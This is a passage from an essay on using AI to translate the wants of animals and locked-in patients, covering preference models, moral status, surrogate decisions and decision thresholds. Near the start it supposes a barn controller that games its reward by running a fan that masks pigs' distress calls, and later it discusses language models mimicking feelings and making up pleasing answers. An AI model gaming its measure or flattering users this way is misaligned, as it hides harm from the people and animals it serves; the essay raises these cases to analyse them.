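βᵢⱼ (vᵢ − vⱼ) + ηᵢⱼ

The v's are the values the person would give the options after careful thought, βᵢⱼ is how much attention they pay, and ηᵢⱼ is a default leaning. Whatever values one assumes, some set of default leanings fits the ratings exactly, so one can't tell from the ratings whether an owner thought about the cat or clicked on the nicer sentence. A larger model can't tell either, and even if it could, it would recover the owner's considered opinion, which may be wrong about the cat.

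A second machine might learn from the translator's reports. If a barn controller gets a reward for every hour without a "distress" report, it may learn to give the pigs more space. It may also learn to run a loud fan that stops the microphone from picking up their squeals. The translator could have passed every test before anyone installed the controller, because nothing was interfering with its input at that point.

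Acting on reports can also make them more accurate. A cat that gets a treat whenever its collar outputs "treats" may soon learn which meow works. That meow then becomes a signal for treats, even if it wasn't one before. This works only if someone acts on the messages and the cat experiences the result, and only for wants that the collar has a message for.

Developers could avoid much of the damage by rewarding the translator when its report matches what the cat then chooses in a blind test, rather than when the report wins approval.

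### Animals in AI alignment

AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems act according to people's intentions and values. In *AI Alignment*, Tse, Moret and colleagues (2025) argue that most proposals largely disregard animals and that developers have strong moral reasons to prevent harm to them when the burden of doing so is small. *Inducing language models to assert their own consciousness restores human beliefs and values* (2026) reports that Tse, Moret and colleagues also expect language models to spread misinformation about animals' needs. A translator built on such a model would use that misinformation to fill in whatever the animal's signal leaves ambiguous.

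Several projects try to change how models treat animals. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) made models more compassionate towards animals, without harming their abilities, by training them on a small number of artificial documents. It also introduced ANIMA, a benchmark for animal compassion. But *Helpfulness Hurts* (2026) found that compassion acquired this way can weaken when developers later train a model to be helpful. It describes non-human interests as "effectively invisible" in the data used to train reward models.

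These projects work on a model's attitudes rather than its knowledge of what animals want. A compassionate model might recommend planting trees for cows to rub against, although cows prefer a rotating brush. *Positive Alignment* (2026) asks AI systems to weigh human prosperity against the flourishing of other animals. That requires comparing how much different beings want things, which a 73% choice doesn't make possible.

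A system that satisfies human preferences may look after animals because people care about them, but what the animals get will then depend on what people believe about them, just as what the cat was said to want depended on the owners' ratings.

### Preferences as the wrong target

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object to the aim of satisfying preferences. People's preferences change and conflict, and people construct them from reasons and values that a list of choices leaves out. They propose that an AI system should instead follow standards suited to its role, such as those of a good assistant, and that everyone with a stake should negotiate these standards.

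The argument is about people, but it could apply to other beings. A barn controller could follow the standards of a good stockkeeper, and a cot monitor could follow those of a good nurse. Translation would then matter less, because a machine can follow a standard like "never leave the pigs without water" without interpreting the pigs' signals. The machine could also refuse a request when a good carer would, such as when an overweight dog begs for treats.

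Pigs and infants can't take part in the negotiation, however, so people would have to represent them and could again mistake their own wishes for those of the pigs or infants. Many standards of good care also depend on what the being wants at that moment. To relieve pain, a nurse has to know whether the infant is in pain, and to separate fighting pigs, a stockkeeper has to distinguish fighting from play. For this, a machine needs faithful reports about a few specific states. Researchers can test those reports much more easily than a reward function covering everything a pig or an infant might want.

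## What a translation can show about who counts morally

A machine can learn what something seeks and avoids before anyone has decided whether that thing matters morally. A thermostat set to 20 °C turns on the heating when the room is colder than that. Connected to a language model, it could send "I'm cold, please warm me up" to its owner's phone. The message would pass the swap test, because it depends on the thermostat's state. But hardly anyone thinks a thermostat feels cold, or that switching it off wrongs it.

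Three claims each need their own evidence: that the being has the reported want, that it feels something, and that it is a moral patient, meaning that its interests count morally for its own sake. When a report is fluent, it is tempting to accept all three together.

### Where the inferences fail

The words in a translation may come from somebody other than the being. *We're now close to cracking the secret language of animals* (Pilcher, 2026) describes Mr Waffles, a Yorkshire terrier who presses buttons that play recorded words. When he presses the button for "hungry" and his owner disagrees, he presses another that plays a swear word. Mr Waffles may well want food, but because people choose what such buttons play, the swear word is no evidence that he is indignant.

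A want can also be real without being felt. Many plants grow towards light, and a sensor could translate this as "I want more sun". The plant does want light in the broad sense of having a state that disposes it to seek or avoid something, but its growth doesn't show whether it feels anything.

The lack of a report shows even less about who counts morally than a report does. If a paralysed woman's communication implant fails overnight, she still has the same interests in the morning. The presumption that she is competent doesn't depend on the device either.

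### Sentience, desire and agency

Many philosophers hold that a being counts morally if it is sentient, meaning it can feel things such as pain or pleasure. Jeremy Bentham argued in 1789 that the question about animals is whether they can suffer, not whether they can reason or talk. On this view, a validated want doesn't settle whether a being counts, but some wants are evidence of feeling. If a lame chicken reliably chose feed containing a painkiller, that would be better evidence of pain than any sentence from a translation collar. Once people have good reason to think a being can feel, knowing what it wants also helps them decide how to treat it.

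The law can recognise sentience without a translation. Jonathan Birch, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, led a 2021 review that shaped the UK's Animal Welfare (Sentience) Act 2022, according to Edge of Sentience's *About Jonathan Birch*. The act covers octopuses, crabs and lobsters. They were included after a review of more than 300 scientific studies, according to *What if We Understood What Animals Are Saying?* (Rodríguez-Garavito, Gruber and colleagues, 2025), a law article about whales.

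Others think a being counts if it has desires that can be fulfilled or frustrated, even if it feels nothing. Validating a translated want would then come close to proving that the being counts. But the thermostat also has a state that a warm room fulfils, so this account needs a stricter definition of desire. One option is to require, as Carruthers does, separate states for information and for goals. To test a cat for this, an experimenter could block its usual way out, show it another and see whether it uses the new route. Critics might reply that a chess program could meet this standard too. If the desire also has to be felt, then whether a being counts depends on sentience again.

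Accounts based on agency tie moral status to acting on one's own goals. On a modest version, a mink that pushes a weighted door to go swimming has a good claim to count. More demanding versions require an agent to understand reasons or duties. New York's highest court used a similar idea in 2022 when it refused to treat an elephant named Happy as a legal person, partly because elephants can't bear legal duties.

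Rodríguez-Garavito and colleagues give the example of two sperm whales. Mysterio was the main babysitter for Fingers's newborn, which later died. About a year later, Mysterio had a calf, and Fingers became its main babysitter. If researchers could translate what whales communicate at such moments, they might find out whether whales understand babysitting as a duty. The wording of the translation would matter a great deal, because a whale would babysit in much the same way whether it meant "I owe you this" or "I like your calf."

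The article concedes that similar evidence about elephants might not have changed the court's decision. Requiring beings to bear duties would also exclude infants and many patients, so it is a poor test of who counts morally, whatever its place in law.

### Sentences that mimic feeling

In 2022, the Google engineer Blake Lemoine said that LaMDA, one of the company's language models, might have feelings. Built In's *Testing for Sentience in AI* discusses the case as an example of what Birch and the philosopher Kristin Andrews call the gaming problem. In an essay excerpted in YFile (2023), York University's news site, they explain that a system without feelings can use the enormous amount of text people have written to mimic behaviour that convinces users it has feelings, even if nobody intends to deceive them.

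Andrews and Birch don't rule out feelings in machines. They argue that if a computer reproduced the organisation of a brain, we shouldn't deny the need for precautions just because it was made of silicon. Language models work very differently from brains, so their words are poor evidence for or against feelings.

A pet translator built on a language model has the same problem. Suppose it outputs "I'm lonely" after 20% of the sounds it picks up, whether the collar is on a dog or on a squeaky toy. By Bayes' rule, the message then doesn't change the probability that the wearer can feel. Faunalytics' *The Ethics Of Using AI To Talk To Animals*, which summarises a 2025 paper, makes the related point that when software translates a whale song as "I'm lonely", it fits the sound into a human template and may misrepresent what the whale was expressing.

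For dogs, the evidence of sentience comes from their brains and behaviour, so a made-up translation doesn't weaken it. But it could hide what the dog feels. Birch told The Guardian in July 2025 that AI often makes up answers that please the user, which could be disastrous for pets. For example, an owner who leaves a dog alone all day would like to hear that the dog is fine.

Fluent sentences could do more damage for crabs or insects. They might convince people who have seen no real evidence, and if someone then showed that the sentences were projections, those people might dismiss the real evidence too.

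### How locked-in people rate their own lives

When a being can't speak, others tend to imagine what its life is like. Locked-in people who can still move their eyes offer a rare chance to check such guesses, because they can answer questions about their lives.

For *A survey on self-assessed well-being*, Bruno, Bernheim and colleagues (2011) sent questionnaires to 168 members of a French patients' association. Associated Press (2011) reports that 65 used a scale to rate their well-being, and 47 of them (72%) were happy. The NESS (2011) points out that only 91 of the 168 replied, and that family members were often present, which might have made patients reluctant to admit how unhappy they were. The most depressed members may not have replied. Even so, the 47 happy patients show that being locked in doesn't make happiness impossible.

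Being happy is also different from wanting treatment. According to *Residual Cognitive Capacities in Patients With Cognitive Motor Dissociation*, 58% of those surveyed would not want to be resuscitated if their heart stopped, and 7% wished for euthanasia. A doctor with a faithful report of "I'm happy" would still have to ask about resuscitation.

Kuzma-Kozakiewicz, Andersen and colleagues (2019) interviewed 19 locked-in people with ALS in Poland, mostly through eye tracking or blinking, for *An observational study on quality of life and preferences to sustain life*. On a scale from the worst time of their lives (−5) to the best (+5), 11 rated their quality of life above zero and eight below. Five had clinically relevant depression. All 17 on invasive ventilation said they would choose it again, although many had first received it in an emergency.

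Their carers, mostly partners or other close relatives, also guessed the patients' answers. They overestimated depression (p = 0.004) and guessed lower quality of life than the patients reported, but the difference in quality of life was not statistically significant (p = 0.20). Only the depression result therefore supports the abstract's statement that carers "significantly underestimated" well-being.

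Aust, Linse and colleagues (2022), in *Quality of life and mental health in the locked-in-state*, found no reliable average difference between 15 German patients' ratings of their own quality of life and their partners' guesses. But large mistakes cancelled out in the average, with eight partners guessing too low and six too high. The patients whose partners guessed too low gave a median rating of 78 on a 100-point scale, compared with 45 for the others. Some of this pattern would arise even if every partner guessed about 60, but such guesses would be of little use to a doctor. Ten of the 15 patients, in turn, overestimated their partner's quality of life.

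Reviews tend to find that outsiders are too pessimistic about patients' quality of life. Yoshiki, Morimoto and Urayama (2023), in *Understanding the Psychological Well-being of Patients With Locked-in Syndrome*, describe it as better than carers and relatives assume. *Towards clinical application of implantable brain–computer interfaces for people with late-stage ALS* adds that the public and doctors with little experience of ALS may also underestimate it.

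The mistake can affect treatment. More than 90% of German neurologists surveyed in *Diagnostic and ethical challenges in disorders of consciousness and locked-in syndrome* would consider limiting life-sustaining treatment for a locked-in patient, at least in some circumstances. Some patients want this, so the result doesn't show that the neurologists misjudge their patients. Some ethicists argue that signs of sentience in an unresponsive patient are a strong reason to stop treatment, because the patient may be suffering terribly. *Ethics of neuroimaging after serious brain injury* disputes this and cites surveys of locked-in patients as a reason to distrust intuitions about such lives. Those surveys are only indirect evidence about unresponsive patients, because they covered people who could communicate and had often had years to adjust.

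A language model that fills gaps in a patient's message may have learned the public's pessimism from its training text. The opposite error is also possible. The surveys make it more plausible that the patients in the retracted 2017 study were happy, but the study's answers still don't count as evidence.

### How well relatives predict choices

If a patient can't decide, many countries ask a relative to decide as the patient would have. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* describes a systematic review of 16 studies that tested how well relatives can do this. In the studies, 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates answered questions about hypothetical illnesses, mostly involving treatment needed to keep the patient alive. The surrogates predicted 68% of the choices correctly, according to *Prediction of life-story narrative for end-of-life surrogate's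 decision-making is inadequate*. Surrogates picked by the patients did no better than legally assigned next of kin, and having discussed the patient's wishes beforehand made no significant difference.

A high accuracy score can mean little when nearly all patients want the same thing. In *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, 200 surrogates each predicted whether their patient would want a clot-dissolving drug after a stroke, and 96% were right. But 195 of the patients wanted the drug, so always answering "yes" would have been right 97.5% of the time. Surrogates identified only one of the five patients who would refuse it.

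These studies also treat patients' own predictions as the ground truth. Nobody can ask an unconscious patient what they want now, and someone who expects to hate being paralysed may adapt to it. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* reports that about 30% of patients change their preferences about end-of-life care unpredictably. *Well-Being After Severe Brain Injury* adds that a surrogate who correctly predicts how a patient would judge their life overall may overlook how pleasant it is from moment to moment.

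Some ethicists want AI to help predict what a patient would want. A "personalised patient preference predictor" (P4) would be a language model trained further on the patient's emails, posts and other writing. *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (2026) defends the idea, partly because surrogates are often wrong and find the task very stressful. In *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, Marchegiani (2026) objects that if the writing shows what the patient wanted, people can read it themselves, and if it doesn't, the model will produce a plausible answer anyway.

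The objection is strongest where the writing contains no relevant evidence. Between the two extremes, a model might find weak clues in thousands of messages that no relative has time to read. Researchers would then need to test it on patients who can still answer, and its predictions would have to be more accurate than both the relatives' predictions and a guess based on what most people choose. Of 26 experienced surrogates interviewed for *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors*, 21 supported using some kind of predictor, though a common worry was that it might be used to deny patients expensive care.

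### How sure to be before acting

How much evidence a report needs depends on what happens if it is wrong. Let p be the probability that a report is faithful, B the benefit of acting on a faithful report, and H the harm of acting on a false one. For simplicity, assume that faithful reports are true and all others are false. Acting is better on average than doing nothing if pB is greater than (1 − p)H, or

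p > H / (B + H)

If the reported request is for an open window, H might be 1 and B 9, so acting is worthwhile once the probability exceeds 10%. If the request is for the withdrawal of life-sustaining treatment, H might be 99 and B 1, so the probability must exceed 99%.

The numbers are illustrative, and people will disagree about them. Someone who thinks keeping a suffering man alive against his will is as bad as letting him die by mistake would set H and B equal and need only 50%. A dispute over the French survey is partly about how to weigh these two errors. Bruno and colleagues proposed a waiting period before end-of-life decisions so that patients could adjust. This would protect patients who would change their minds, but it would keep those who wouldn't alive longer against their will. According to BioEdge, the ethicist Julian Savulescu strongly objected to denying death to depressed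 locked-in patients who want it.

A device's accuracy is not the same as p. Suppose 7% of a group of patients want to die, and a brain interface gives the right answer 95% of the time, whether that answer is yes or no. Among 1,000 patients, it will report this wish for about 67 of the 70 who have it and about 47 of the 930 who don't. Only 59% of the reports "I want to die" will be true. Getting the same answer three times in a row would raise this to 99.8%, but only if the errors were independent, which they probably weren't with the German man's speller.

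The same calculation can include doubt about whether a being can feel. Suppose a system reports that farmed crabs want cooler water, and again H is 1 and B is 9. If only sentient beings count, cooling the water helps only if the report is faithful and crabs can feel, so the probability that both are true has to exceed 10%. If crabs had a 20% chance of being sentient, the report would need a more than 50% chance of being faithful.

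Birch's own approach doesn't depend on such a formula. He calls a being a "sentience candidate" if the evidence makes it a realistic possibility that it can feel, and argues that this is enough to justify precautions in proportion to the risk. SelfAwarePatterns' *The edge of sentience in AI* explains that the category could include a computer emulation of a brain. Almost anything could conceivably feel, so requiring evidence keeps precaution within limits. People can still disagree about how much to spend on crabs when the same money would certainly help dogs. Precaution also doesn't require a translation. A realistic possibility that crabs feel pain is a reason to avoid boiling them alive, regardless of a machine's output.

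### Animals' views in court

César Rodríguez-Garavito, who runs the More Than Human Life (MOTH) Program at New York University, hopes AI will bring animals' perspectives into legal decisions. OpenGlobalRights' *Listening to the more-than-human world* suggests that decoded communication could give courts evidence of animals' preferences and suffering. Rodríguez-Garavito and colleagues think decoded communication could strengthen the use of existing US laws against underwater noise, and perhaps support new rights, such as freedom from torture.

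Some of the best evidence in their article needs no translation. Ship traffic deprives right whales in Cape Cod Bay of 50% to 70% of their opportunities to communicate, according to the marine scientist Christopher Clark. During seismic surveys off California, some gray whales came into the surf, apparently to get away from the noise. Like a mink pushing open a weighted door, those whales accepted hardship, in their case to avoid something. A court could give that behavior more weight than an English sentence worded by a language model.

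Better knowledge may not be enough to change the law. The article estimates that ships kill 20,000 whales a year and that fishing gear accidentally kills at least 300,000 whales, dolphins and porpoises. Governments have known about both for years. Rodríguez-Garavito still thinks language would help, arguing in Atmos' *AI Could Help Us Talk to Animals* that it would boost animals' moral standing "in a way that suffering alone hasn't".

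This may be right as a prediction about people. The 1970 album *Songs of the Humpback Whale* helped start the movement to save whales, although nobody knew what the songs meant. But it would be a mistake to use language as the standard for who counts. Faunalytics warns that octopuses and insects might stay silent while people reward the animals that seem to talk. Without an agreed test, people could also dismiss any message they disliked, such as a demand for freedom, as a translation error, and accept any they liked.

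In November 2025, Rodríguez-Garavito's programme published the PEPP Framework (Prepare, Engage, Prevent, Protect). MOTH Program's *Technology & Ecology* describes its twelve principles as guardrails for animal communication technology. According to Bioneers' *Listening Is Not Neutral*, researchers should plan rigorous studies, consult widely, including with Indigenous experts, and put the animals' interests at the centre, and anyone who introduces a risk has to justify it. David Gruber, the founder of Project CETI, told Mongabay that even routine recording and playback can cause stress (*Scientists call for ethics rules as AI fuels animal communication research*, 2026).

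The framework allows research to continue and puts the burden of proof on the right people. But it is not law, and as Bioneers describes it, it focuses more on preventing harm than on how accurate a translation must be before a court or a farmer relies on it.

### Machine reports of contentment

Farms, zoos and tour operators would benefit from a machine that reported that their animals were content. Faunalytics warns that translation could obscure the suffering in factory farming. This could happen without fraud, because a producer choosing among ten companies' monitoring systems for pigs could buy the one that output "content" most often.

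The ethicist Leonie Bossert, quoted in Wild Animal Initiative's *AI is learning to talk to wild animals* (2025), wants guidelines that would keep AI from benefiting industries that "systemically overlook animals' interests in avoiding suffering and continuing to live". Such guidelines would stop these companies from using translations as advertising. But a strict ban might deny animals in the worst conditions a system that could detect pain or illness. In Positive News' *We want to change the way humans relate*, Birch describes AI as both a risk to animals and a tool for finding out what they want.

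The decision rule suggests treating reports of distress differently from reports of contentment. A false report of distress may lead a farmer to spend half an hour on an unnecessary inspection, so even an unreliable system can be worth heeding. But if a farmer acts on a false report of contentment, a sow may be left suffering in a narrow stall for months. If that harm is scored as 9 and the money saved by leaving a contented sow there as 1, acting on a report of contentment is justified only if it is more than 90% likely to be faithful.

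Producers could fairly object that nobody will buy a system whose output can only get them into trouble. Regulators could therefore count reports of contentment in a producer's favor once such reports have matched the animals' own choices in blind tests. A sow that is content in her stall should stay there when someone opens the gate, even after having a few weeks to get used to what is outside.
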